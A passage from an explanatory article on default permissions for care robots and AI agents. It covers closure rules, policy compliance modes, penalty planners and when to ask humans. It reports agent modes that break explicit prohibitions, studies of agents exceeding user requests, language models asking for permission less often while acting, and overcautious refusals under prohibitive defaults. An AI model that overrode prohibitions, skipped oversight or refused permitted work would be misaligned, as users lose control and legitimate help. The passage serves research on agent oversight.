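This removes the loop, but an action that somebody forgot to mark as sensitive still gets the permissive default. The sorting therefore needs its own default. The cautious choice is to replace "not sensitive(a)" with the explicit negation "-sensitive(a)", so that only actions classified as not sensitive get the permissive default. The robot can ask about the rest.

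Labelling every action by hand is slow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model label software agents' tools by their consequences, such as spending money, deleting something or reading private data. The user then chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each consequence. If several rules match an action, the strictest applies, and if none does, the program asks the user. On 100 tools that the model hadn't seen, its main label agreed with people's in 90% of cases and its full set of labels in 69%.

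The model labeled each tool using only its name, description and possible inputs, not what the agent was about to do with it. A robot's "carry object" tool would get the same labels whether the object was a cushion or a knife. The labels for a robot should depend on the object, the place and the people present as well as the type of action.

Users may not want to fix the defaults in advance either. In Yan's experiment, 35 people without a software background set one rule for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

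People also disagree about when asking is needed. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios for software agents, most of them in pairs that differ in a single respect: whether the user requested the action, how costly a mistake would be, whether the user could undo it, or who would see the result. One pair contrasts moving a file to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, with deleting it permanently. Three computer science students chose whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on only 79 scenarios. Agreement might well be lower among a resident, a husband and a nurse.

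Pochampally also gave the scenarios to ten language models. When an action became irreversible, the models chose to act less often, by 17 to 63 percentage points, although some of the paired scenarios also differed in other ways. Most models' choices changed little when other people would see the result. Their choices are therefore a poor basis for a care robot's privacy defaults, since the harm in disclosing a prescription depends almost entirely on who hears it. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also cared about whether they could undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what had happened.

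### Three grades of compliance

A planner has to identify which steps of a plan the norms leave open so that it applies a default only to those steps. *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems* (Gelfond and Lobo, 2008) presents AOPL, a policy language that makes this distinction. Its rules may be strict or may hold only "normally", and the policy writer can rank the second kind. In one example, officers normally may not command missions they authorised, but colonels may, because the rule about colonels has priority.

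- **Strongly compliant**: the policy yields permitted(a), as when a colonel takes command.
- **Non-compliant**: the policy yields -permitted(a), as when a captain takes command of a mission that he authorised.
- **Weakly compliant**: the policy does not yield -permitted(a), as when a captain takes command of a mission that somebody else authorised.

The colonel also meets the definition of weak compliance, since the policy doesn't forbid a colonel to take command. Inclezan proves that every strongly compliant action is weakly compliant, just as von Wright's strongly permitted acts are all weakly permitted. A planner that looks for weak compliance therefore treats the glass of water and the photograph alike. For this reason, she and later authors grade unregulated actions separately, as "underspecified". Read literally, the definition of weak compliance also covers an action on which two unranked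 rules disagree, because the policy forbids it in only one of two answer sets.

Robots often do two things at once, which also makes compliance harder to grade. Under Inclezan's definitions, a set of simultaneous actions is non-compliant only if the policy forbids every action in it. If the robot fetches water while telling a visitor about the medical record, the combination has no grade. In *APIA*, Meyer and Inclezan (2021) use a safer definition, under which one forbidden action makes the whole set non-compliant. They also reserve "weakly compliant" for underspecified cases.

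### Alice and the busy colleague

APIA is an architecture for agents that pursue goals under an AOPL policy. Whoever controls the agent chooses one of six authorisation modes, which determine what kinds of action its plans may contain.

| Mode | Expressly permitted actions | Unregulated actions | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paranoid | yes | never | never |
| Cautious | preferred | if no fully permitted plan exists | never |
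| Subordinate | yes | yes | never |
| Best effort | preferred | second choice | last resort |
| Subordinate when possible | yes | yes | last resort |
| Utilitarian | yes | yes | yes |

Paranoid mode amounts to prohibitive closure and subordinate mode to permissive closure. Cautious mode lies between them, since the agent takes a fully permitted route if it can find one but still acts if it can't. The last three modes go beyond any closure rule because they let the agent break explicit prohibitions.

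The program implements the modes by adding special steps to plans. An unregulated action needs an accompanying step that waives the need for permission, and a forbidden action needs a different step that waives the prohibition. A paranoid agent may use neither, while a cautious or best-effort agent uses as few as possible. The planner can therefore compare two imperfect plans, but only by counting these steps, so a cautious care robot would carry a knife past a toddler once rather than move two chairs, even though carrying the knife is more dangerous.

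Meyer and Inclezan illustrate the modes with an agent called Alice, who is in the first of four rooms in a row and wants to greet Bob in the fourth. The policy permits her to greet anyone who isn't busy, and to greet a busy person if she has knocked on the door. Bob isn't busy, so Alice plans to walk through the three doors and greet him without knocking, which the policy expressly permits. When she reaches the third room, she sees that Bob has started working. The policy no longer permits her to greet him without knocking, but it doesn't forbid it either, so the last step of her plan has become unregulated.

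A utilitarian Alice walks in and greets him. A paranoid Alice drops the plan and makes a new one that includes a knock. A best-effort Alice does the same, because a fully permitted plan is available. The paranoid and best-effort modes differ only when knocking doesn't make a fully permitted plan possible.

| Situation | Paranoid | Best effort | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is busy and Alice can knock | knocks, then greets him | knocks, then greets him | greets him without knocking |
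| Bob is busy and Alice can't knock | waits | greets him without knocking | greets him without knocking |
| Bob is busy, and the policy forbids greeting a busy supervisor like him | waits | greets him | greets him |

In the first two situations, a subordinate Alice would act like the utilitarian Alice, and a cautious Alice would act like the best-effort Alice. Both would wait in the third.

In APIA the mode applies to the whole agent, although Meyer and Inclezan suggest that its controller might eventually switch modes in the middle of an activity. A household would want to set the mode for each kind of action, perhaps paranoid for photographs and private information, and subordinate for furniture. Each step of a plan would then have to satisfy the mode for its kind of action.

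### Penalties for breaking rules

The best-effort Alice breaks an explicit rule just to say hello, because APIA has no measure of how serious a violation is. Tummala and Inclezan (2025) add such a measure in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*. The designer attaches a penalty, initially between one and three points, to each prohibition or duty, and the planner adds up the points for every rule a plan breaks. In their main example, a self-driving car in a small simulated city gets two points for driving past a stop sign and three for exceeding the speed limit by 20 mph or more.

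The controller also signals to the planner whether there is an emergency. In an emergency, the planner looks for the fastest plan and uses penalties only to choose between equally fast ones. Otherwise, it minimises penalties first and time second. For one journey, the emergency plan takes 30 units of time and incurs 15 penalty points, because the car enters a street marked "Do not enter" and speeds on all four stretches of road. The ordinary plan, which includes a stop for a school bus, takes 67 units and incurs no points.

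In an emergency, saving one unit of time outweighs any number of penalty points. Tummala and Inclezan therefore give the rules about pedestrians and school buses a much higher penalty, such as 50, and exclude every plan that incurs it. In one test where pedestrians are crossing on the car's route, the new planner makes the car stop for them. An earlier planner by Harders and Inclezan (2023), which in its risky mode minimises only the number of steps, makes the car drive on. But the new planner's car approaches the crossing at 85 mph where the limit is 25, because the highest ordinary penalty is three points and 85 mph therefore incurs no higher a penalty than 45 mph.

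In six of 13 traffic scenarios, the new planner's emergency plans were longer than the earlier planner's because the car stopped for people. The new planner took 3.6 to 18.6 seconds to find a plan, while the earlier one took less than two. A revised version cut this to 2.6 to 6 seconds, which is acceptable before a journey but slow for a robot that must replan halfway across a road. In a second set of tests, where an agent moved through a building with locked doors and sometimes a fire, the new planner took less than half a second and the earlier one took 2.3 to 3.4 seconds.

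Only prohibitions and duties can carry penalties, so a plan made up entirely of unregulated actions incurs no penalty points, just like a plan that the policy expressly permits. The penalty scheme therefore implies permissive closure. The earlier planner's safe mode favoured plans with a high proportion of expressly permitted actions, but the penalty scheme does not. Tummala (2023), in *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming*, an early outline of the project, noted that nobody can write a penalty for every possible action and asked whether the remaining actions should have a default value.

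A default penalty would be a flexible alternative to the closure rules. With a penalty of zero, the planner follows permissive closure, and with one high enough to outweigh any benefit, it follows prohibitive closure. In between, it prefers permitted plans without ruling out all others. The designer could set a different penalty for each kind of action, but would need a way to choose each value.

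### A cost rule for unregulated actions

Elementary decision theory offers one. Let p be the chance that the people concerned would forbid the action if somebody asked them, and H the harm if the robot does it anyway. Let B be the benefit lost if the robot refuses an action they would have allowed, and c the cost of asking. The expected costs are then

acting: pH

refusing: (1 − p)B

asking: c

and the robot should choose whichever is lowest. The table works through three actions with invented values and c = 1.

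| Action | p | H | B | Acting | Refusing | Asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing away old papers | 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 1 | ask |
| Moving a chair | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 1 | act |
| Photographing a visitor | 0.6 | 100 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.2 | 1 | refuse |

People are equally likely to object to what the robot does with the papers and what it does with the chair. The only reason the robot should ask about the papers is that a mistake with them would be fifty times as harmful as a mistake with the chair.

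Asking is the best choice when

c/H < p < 1 − c/B.

For the papers, this means any p between 1% and 80%, so a rough estimate is good enough. For the photograph there is no such range, because the picture is worth less than the trouble of asking about it. Permissive closure corresponds to ignoring H, and prohibitive closure to ignoring B. Ignoring B can lead to a large loss, as with the heater. If p = 0.1, H = 5 and B = 200, the expected loss is 0.5 from unplugging it and 180 from refusing, so the robot should unplug it without asking.

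### Where the cost rule breaks down

The robot often doesn't know p, but past decisions can help it estimate p for familiar kinds of action. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a program that predicts whether a user would let an agent share certain data, using earlier choices by that user and similar users. It was right in 85.1% of all cases, and 94.4% of its high-confidence predictions were right. Suppose its high-confidence predictions of consent are wrong 5.6% of the time. The expected harm of acting on one is then 5.6 if H is 100, so the robot should still ask, but only about 0.11 if H is 2, so the robot can go ahead.

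A new camera comes with no past decisions. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the robot can instead compare the worst cases, which are H for acting, B for refusing and c for asking. It would still ask about the papers and refuse to take the photograph, but it would now also ask about the chair.

Irreversible harm is a problem even when p is known. Suppose the robot clears out an attic with 1,000 items, and for each one p = 0.001 and H = 500. The expected harm of throwing an item away is 0.5, and the burden of asking about it is 1, so the robot throws everything away without asking. On average it destroys one thing that the family would have kept, perhaps the only photograph of a grandmother. The rule favors this because the burden of 1,000 questions would be twice the expected harm. A family that disagrees needs a fixed limit, like Tummala and Inclezan's exclusion to protect pedestrians.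 The robot can also look for a reversible version of the action. If it puts the old papers in a box for a month, H might fall from 100 to 2, and it no longer needs to ask.

Sometimes there is nobody to ask. The robot then has only two options, and acting is better if

p < B/(B + H).

For the papers, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%, so with p at 10% the robot should leave them alone. For the heater, the threshold is 200/205, or about 97.6%, so the robot should unplug it unless the household would almost certainly object. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) is stricter. Its agents may stay silent, ask, assist (for example with a suggestion) or act, but they may not act when authorisation is unknown, though they may still ask for it. While everyone is asleep at night, such a robot could sound an alarm but could not unplug the heater.

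People may also be reachable but busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that is stuck on a task and can either search for the missing information itself or submit a question. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of failed searches, which rises with the penalty for asking. In the paper's example, the agent asks at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failure if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. After asking, the agent may keep searching while the human is unavailable. A care robot could similarly check whether an earlier answer covers the case before it wakes anyone.

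The rule also assumes that people answer correctly, which Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had set rules in advance saw fewer prompts than those who approved every action separately (10.9 instead of 18), but the share of excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. The agent carried out 148 excessive actions under their rules, 133 of them because the participant approved them when asked. Some participants may not have minded these actions, but others probably approved them without much thought.

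Let e be the chance that somebody approves an action that they would forbid on reflection. Asking then costs

c + epH.

If e = 0.5, asking about the papers comes to 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 6, more than the 4.5 for refusing, so the robot should leave them where they are. It should ask only if e is below 0.35. Frequent questions about trivial things could easily push e above that level, so the robot should save its questions for actions where the answer matters.

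A language model controlling a robot may not ask when it should. All ten models in Pochampally's study stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules, they made the correct decision at least 97% of the time. Builders should therefore write down when the robot must ask, and test whether it does so while carrying out a task.

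### Choosing which question to ask

A robot with many unregulated actions can't ask about all of them. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents an early method for choosing which ones to ask about. The method sorts the things a robot's plan might change into three groups: those the robot may change, those it may not, and those nobody has told it about. The robot treats changes to the third group as forbidden, as under prohibitive closure, until the user says otherwise.

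In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a carpet and would dirty it. Other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving a box. The program works out the best plan for each possible combination of answers and discards every object that none of these plans would change. This removes one box and one door, because no answer about them could affect what the robot does.

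The program then chooses one question about a limited number of objects. Suppose a care robot knows a safe route that takes ten minutes. A route across the carpet takes four minutes and a route that requires moving a box takes six, but the robot may ask about only one of these two faster routes.

- **If it asks about the carpet**, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits but the box isn't. The robot takes ten minutes, although the other question would have got it there in six, so it loses four.
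- **If it asks about the box**, the worst case is that the box is off limits but the carpet isn't. The robot takes ten minutes instead of four, so it loses six.

The robot asks about the carpet because doing so makes the greatest possible loss, known as the maximum regret, smaller. This calculation doesn't use p, which helps when nobody can estimate it. When the robot has an estimate, ignoring it can waste time. If there is only a 5% chance that the household would allow a dirty carpet but a 90% chance that it would let the robot move the box, asking about the carpet saves an average of 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 minutes, while asking about the box saves 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 minutes.

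Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten carpets in random places. The method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search in less time. Its advantage over a simpler, greedy method was greatest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. A poorly chosen question slows the robot but does not make it less safe, because the robot still changes only what it has permission to change. This protection covers only effects that the designer has represented. Taking a photograph moves nothing in the room, so the program would ignore it unless the designer had listed "an image of the visitor exists" among the things the robot might change.

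The 2018 method works best for a robot that already knows one safe plan. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), consider a robot that knows of none, because every route would change something it hasn't asked about. Their algorithm tries to ask about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that there isn't one. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) studies agents that don't know about their side effects and so can't ask about them. It proposes that they learn from users' feedback or that people change the surroundings to prevent the harm. If a robot might push a dirty box across a rug, for example, the household could roll up the rug.

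## Checking a set of rules for gaps

Once a household has chosen its defaults, the designer can estimate how often the robot will rely on them by counting the actions that the norm base doesn't cover. A poor default seldom matters if the norms cover nearly everything the robot does, but if they cover only half, the default applies as often as all the written norms together.

### Counting the unregulated cases

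The count has five steps:

1. List the types of action the robot can perform and the features of a situation that could change people's judgement of them, such as the place and the company.
2. For each combination, compute whether the norms forbid it, permit it, do both or do neither. The default has to be switched off for this, since otherwise no combination would come out as unregulated.
3. Count the unregulated combinations and the conflicting ones.
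4. Ask the household to judge a sample of the unregulated combinations and all of the conflicting ones.
5. Add norms where the default would go wrong, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the care robot has 20 types of action, and its designer distinguishes five places (kitchen, bathroom, bedroom, living room and hall) and three kinds of company (nobody, the resident alone, and the resident with a visitor). This makes 20 × 5 × 3 = 300 combinations. The prohibitions cover 90 of them and the permissions cover 60, with 6 falling under both. Together, the norms cover 90 + 60 − 6 = 144 combinations and leave 156, or 52%, to the default. The six conflicts may be intended exceptions, but the designer has to check that the program resolves each one as the household wants.

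The household then judges 30 of the 156 unregulated combinations, picked at random. Suppose it would allow 21 and forbid 9. Permissive closure would be wrong about roughly 30% of the 156, or 47 combinations, and prohibitive closure about the other 109. With a sample of only 30, the true share that the household would forbid could easily be as low as 15% or as high as 45%. A random sample is also a poor way to find a rare danger. If just one of the 156 combinations is dangerous, the sample has an 81% chance (126/156) of missing it. The designer should therefore also ask the household about the combinations that look most harmful.

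The household's answer about one combination often suggests a norm that covers several. If the household objects to the robot photographing a visitor in the hall, it probably objects in the other four places too, so one prohibition closes five gaps. A permission to move furniture anywhere, whoever is present, covers 15 combinations. If 12 of these were unregulated and the household had already forbidden the robot to move anything in the bedroom, the permission would close 12 gaps but conflict with the prohibition in the other three combinations.

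| | Only forbidden | Only permitted | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84 | 54 | 6 | 156 |
| After a ban on photographing visitors | 89 | 54 | 6 | 151 |
| After a permission to move furniture as well | 86 | 66 | 9 | 139 |

The permission closes twelve gaps but creates three new conflicts, so the designer has to recount after every change.

### What the percentage depends on

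The 52% figure depends heavily on how finely the designer describes the actions. Suppose "carry an object" is unregulated in all 15 situations, and the designer replaces it with ten entries for ten kinds of object. Of the resulting 435 combinations, 291 (67%) are unregulated. If the designer instead splits into ten an action that the household has forbidden everywhere, such as throwing things away, only 156 of the 435 (36%) are unregulated. The robot and its norms are the same in all three cases. The percentage is therefore useful for comparing two versions of a norm base described in the same terms, but not for comparing two robots.

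Counting the unregulated combinations also gives every combination the same weight. A robot that mostly fetches water may rely on the default in only one action out of twenty, even though half the combinations are unregulated. Once the robot is in use, the designer can weight each combination by how often it occurs in the log.

More seriously, the count can't include anything the vocabulary leaves out. The list above has only one kind of visitor, so carrying a knife past a toddler counts as the same combination as carrying it past the toddler's father. Photography is missing if the designer wrote the list before the robot had a camera. The designer can make such omissions less likely by compiling the list from the robot's equipment instead of its intended tasks. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues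 (2026) start with everything that lets the robot perceive or affect its surroundings. They point out that a camera for recognising residents or detecting falls raises questions about the privacy of bystanders.

### Tracing a gap to its cause

A count shows how many combinations need attention but not which norms to change. Inclezan, who calls unregulated actions "underspecified", proposes a framework for AOPL policies that also identifies the statements responsible for a problem. It stores each rule as data, with a label, a conclusion, a list of conditions and the original English sentence. An answer set program can then work out which rules apply in a given state and print the sentences for those that cause the problem.

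Her main example extends the policy about officers and missions. It includes these statements:

- An officer is not allowed to command a mission they authorised.
- A colonel is allowed to command a mission they authorised.
- An officer must command a mission if a superior orders it.

Suppose a programmer translates the two statements about authorised missions literally, as strict rules:

-permitted(command) if authorised

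permitted(command) if colonel

For a colonel who authorised the mission, both conditions hold, so the program derives that commanding is both permitted and not permitted. The policy is *inconsistent* for this action in this state. The framework outputs the two English sentences and the facts that made them apply, which are the officer's rank and the authorisation.

The author might then make both rules hold only "normally". Each rule then applies unless the other does, so the program has one answer set in which the colonel may take command and another in which the colonel may not. Inclezan calls this *ambiguous*, and the framework reports the same pair of sentences. If the author gives the rule about colonels priority, only the answer set with the permission remains.

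| Officer | Strict rules | "Normally", no priority | "Normally", colonel rule first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel who authorised the mission | inconsistent | ambiguous | permitted |
| Captain who authorised the mission | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Captain, somebody else authorised it | underspecified | underspecified | underspecified |
| Colonel, somebody else authorised it | permitted | permitted | permitted |

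Gelfond and Lobo assumed that the contradictory statements were meant to have exceptions. Inclezan objects that this leaves the decision to a programmer who may know less about the subject than the policy's author, and that it doesn't work for large policies.

The bottom row of the table shows a limit of any such check. The English sentence permits colonels to command missions *they authorised*, but the rule in the paper omits that condition and permits them to command any mission. The rule therefore permits the colonel in the bottom row to command the mission, although the sentence leaves that case unregulated. The framework can't detect this mismatch because it analyses only the rules and prints the sentences without analysing them, so the author still has to compare the two.

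The framework distinguishes two causes of underspecified actions. If no rule mentions the action, the message is "There are no authorization rules about" it, as it would be for the care robot moving the chair. If rules exist but don't apply, the message lists each rule and the conditions that fail. For example, the household forbids the robot to give medicine without a nurse's instruction. Once a nurse has given the instruction, the prohibition no longer applies, but no norm permits giving the medicine either. Unless the program treats the instruction as a permission, a robot under prohibitive closure would refuse to give the medicine. The household probably believes it has already permitted the action, so this kind of gap is easy to overlook, though usually easy to fix.

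The framework also detects clashes between duties and permissions and ranks them by urgency. The most urgent is a duty to do something forbidden, such as when a superior orders a captain to command a mission that the captain authorised. Next is a duty to refrain from something permitted, and last is a duty to do something underspecified. This order suits permissive closure. Under prohibitive closure, a program that doesn't count duties as permissions would not carry out a duty to do something underspecified, so the designer should treat that clash as being as urgent as a duty to do something forbidden.

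Inclezan's paper supplies the definitions and the logic programs but leaves a user-friendly tool to future work. Its method assumes complete information about the state, so it can't be used to check what happens when the bathroom sensor fails. It also analyses only one action in one state at a time. Twenty yes-or-no facts give 2^20 states, or just over a million, so the designer has to choose a manageable selection, such as the 15 situations in the count.

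### Asking people for norms

Once the designer knows where the gaps are, someone has to decide what the norms should be. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for developing SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules with users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and others. Its example is a robot that helps people dress.

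The participants begin with broad principles, such as autonomy and privacy, and turn each into something a robot can act on. Respecting autonomy, for instance, becomes obtaining consent. They then go through the robot's capabilities, ask how each could affect the principles, and write simple rules. One such rule is that the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to. Next they look for concerns that the rule raises, try to settle conflicts between principles, and add exceptions. The curtain rule protects autonomy but threatens privacy, so they add that if the user is undressed, the robot should keep the curtains closed and explain why. Refusing may upset the user, so they add that the robot should open them anyway if the user is highly distressed. They stop when further refinement would no longer increase anyone's confidence in the rule.

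The method asks what the robot must do and what it must not do, but it has no stage for asking what the robot may do. When Townsend and colleagues write about permission, they mean the user's consent. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate the rules into logic, and their translation has no symbol for permission either. Each statement in it is either a fact that the robot senses or a duty to do or not do something. The curtain rule becomes three conditions:

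- asked and dressed → must open
- asked, undressed and not highly distressed → must not open, and must say why
- asked, undressed and highly distressed → must open

The facts "asked", "dressed" and "highly distressed" can combine in eight ways. The rule settles the four in which the user has asked and leaves the other four to the default. Under permissive closure, a robot that opens the curtains every morning without being asked could therefore do so while the user is undressed. Townsend and colleagues also have a rule that the robot should close the curtains when dressing the user, but it doesn't cover a user who is undressed for some other reason.

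The word "unless" can create gaps too. Troquard and colleagues argue that "The robot should open the curtains unless the user is undressed" doesn't forbid opening them when the user is undressed, although it seems to. They use the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". A speaker can add, without contradiction, that if Ana is in Rome she may still attend remotely. "Unless" therefore removes a duty without replacing it. To close the gap, whoever writes the rule has to add an "in which case" clause that says what happens then, as the full curtain rule does.

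Calinescu and colleagues add automated checks that come closer to testing permissions. Participants list behaviours that the robot must avoid and functions that must remain possible. The software labels a rule set insufficient if it fails to prevent a listed behaviour, and over-restrictive if it blocks a listed function. In one example, a home-care robot must call emergency support when it finds a person on the floor, unless the person doesn't assent. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rules would prevent the robot from calling for help. The remedy is to apply the exception only to people who respond, which requires a way to tell whether someone is responsive.

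These checks test only the behaviours and functions that somebody listed. A function can also remain possible without any norm permitting it, in which case a robot under prohibitive closure still won't perform it. Calinescu and colleagues list the question of when a rule set is sufficient as an open problem. For each capability, a designer using the method could also ask when the robot may use it without being told to. The answers would supply permissions that the method doesn't otherwise collect.

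### How long a check can take

A program can quickly compute 300 statuses from simple lists of norms. The computation can take far longer if permissions follow from other permissions. In the permission bases of Ciabattoni and colleagues, for example, the program must check whether a permission holds in every model that fits the designer's assumptions. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete. It is co-NP-complete for the older logic that theirs extends, a version of the philosopher Lennart Åqvist's system F.

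In the older logic, whenever a permission doesn't follow, there is a fairly small counterexample, a model whose number of states grows only moderately with the length of the question. A program may need a long time to find the counterexample but can check it quickly, as is typical of co-NP problems. In the permission-base logic, a counterexample may need exponentially many states. Ciabattoni and colleagues construct a set of statements that describes n choices between left and right and holds only in models with at least 2^n states, which is more than a billion for 30 choices. Counterexamples can be this large because explicit allowances can make states impossible to compare, such as one where the robot fetches water and another where it opens the door. In the older logic, a program can rank the states from worst to best and keep only a few of them.

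A PSPACE problem needs only a moderate amount of memory, but a program may have to reuse that memory for an exponentially long time, much as a player could work out who wins a board game by trying every move and every reply. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest PSPACE problems. No known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A check that finishes at once for 20 allowances may not finish in a practical amount of time for 200. If each extra allowance doubles the time, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more.

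These results describe the worst case, and an ordinary household's norms may be much easier to check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow makes the general point that existing solvers may work well on the instances people care about, even if no method is fast for every instance of such hard problems. Ciabattoni and colleagues give a compact translation of their problem into quantified Boolean formulas, for which such solvers exist. A designer should time the check on the actual norm base, run it before the robot starts work, and record any question that runs out of time as undecided. Counting the action as unregulated would suggest that a norm is missing when the program may only have failed to derive one.

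Checking can still be hard in a simpler rule language. Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a duty follows from a set of SLEEC rules is co-NP-complete, although it becomes fast under tight restrictions on the form of the rules. Letting the permission base differ from state to state would allow more expressive norms, such as "the nurse may permit the robot to enter", but it makes the check EXPTIME-hard. Any method then provably needs exponential time in the worst case.

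### Signs that the default was wrong

Even a careful count will miss some gaps, which will appear only when the robot is in use. Finding them requires a log that records whether a norm or the default decided each case. Penalties for violations, as in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), won't reveal such gaps.

Under permissive closure, the main sign of a gap is a cluster of complaints about actions that no norm covers. Suppose the default allowed 400 actions in a month and people complained about 12 of them, or 3%. If 9 of the complaints concern photographs, and the robot took only 15, people objected to 60% of the photographs and to less than 1% of everything else, so the household needs a norm about photographs. A lack of complaints is weaker evidence, because people may not have noticed what the robot did. Somebody should therefore also review a few actions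 that drew no complaints.

Under prohibitive closure, the designer should look for clusters of refusals, especially where people then do the task themselves or reword the command until the robot accepts it. The log should also include plans that the default rejects without anyone noticing, such as a plan to unplug the heater at night. If the robot asks about unregulated actions, getting the same answer every time also suggests a missing rule. For example, twenty approved requests to move a chair suggest a missing permission, unless people were approving everything without reading it.

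If the log contains an action that is not in the designer's list, the vocabulary is out of date, perhaps because a software update has given the robot a new skill. The designer then has to add the action and repeat the count.

If most of the robot's mistakes involve one action, such as taking photographs, adding a single norm will usually correct them. But if the mistakes are spread over dozens of actions of the same kind, with only one or two complaints or refusals for each, the household would do better to change the default for that kind of action than to keep adding norms.
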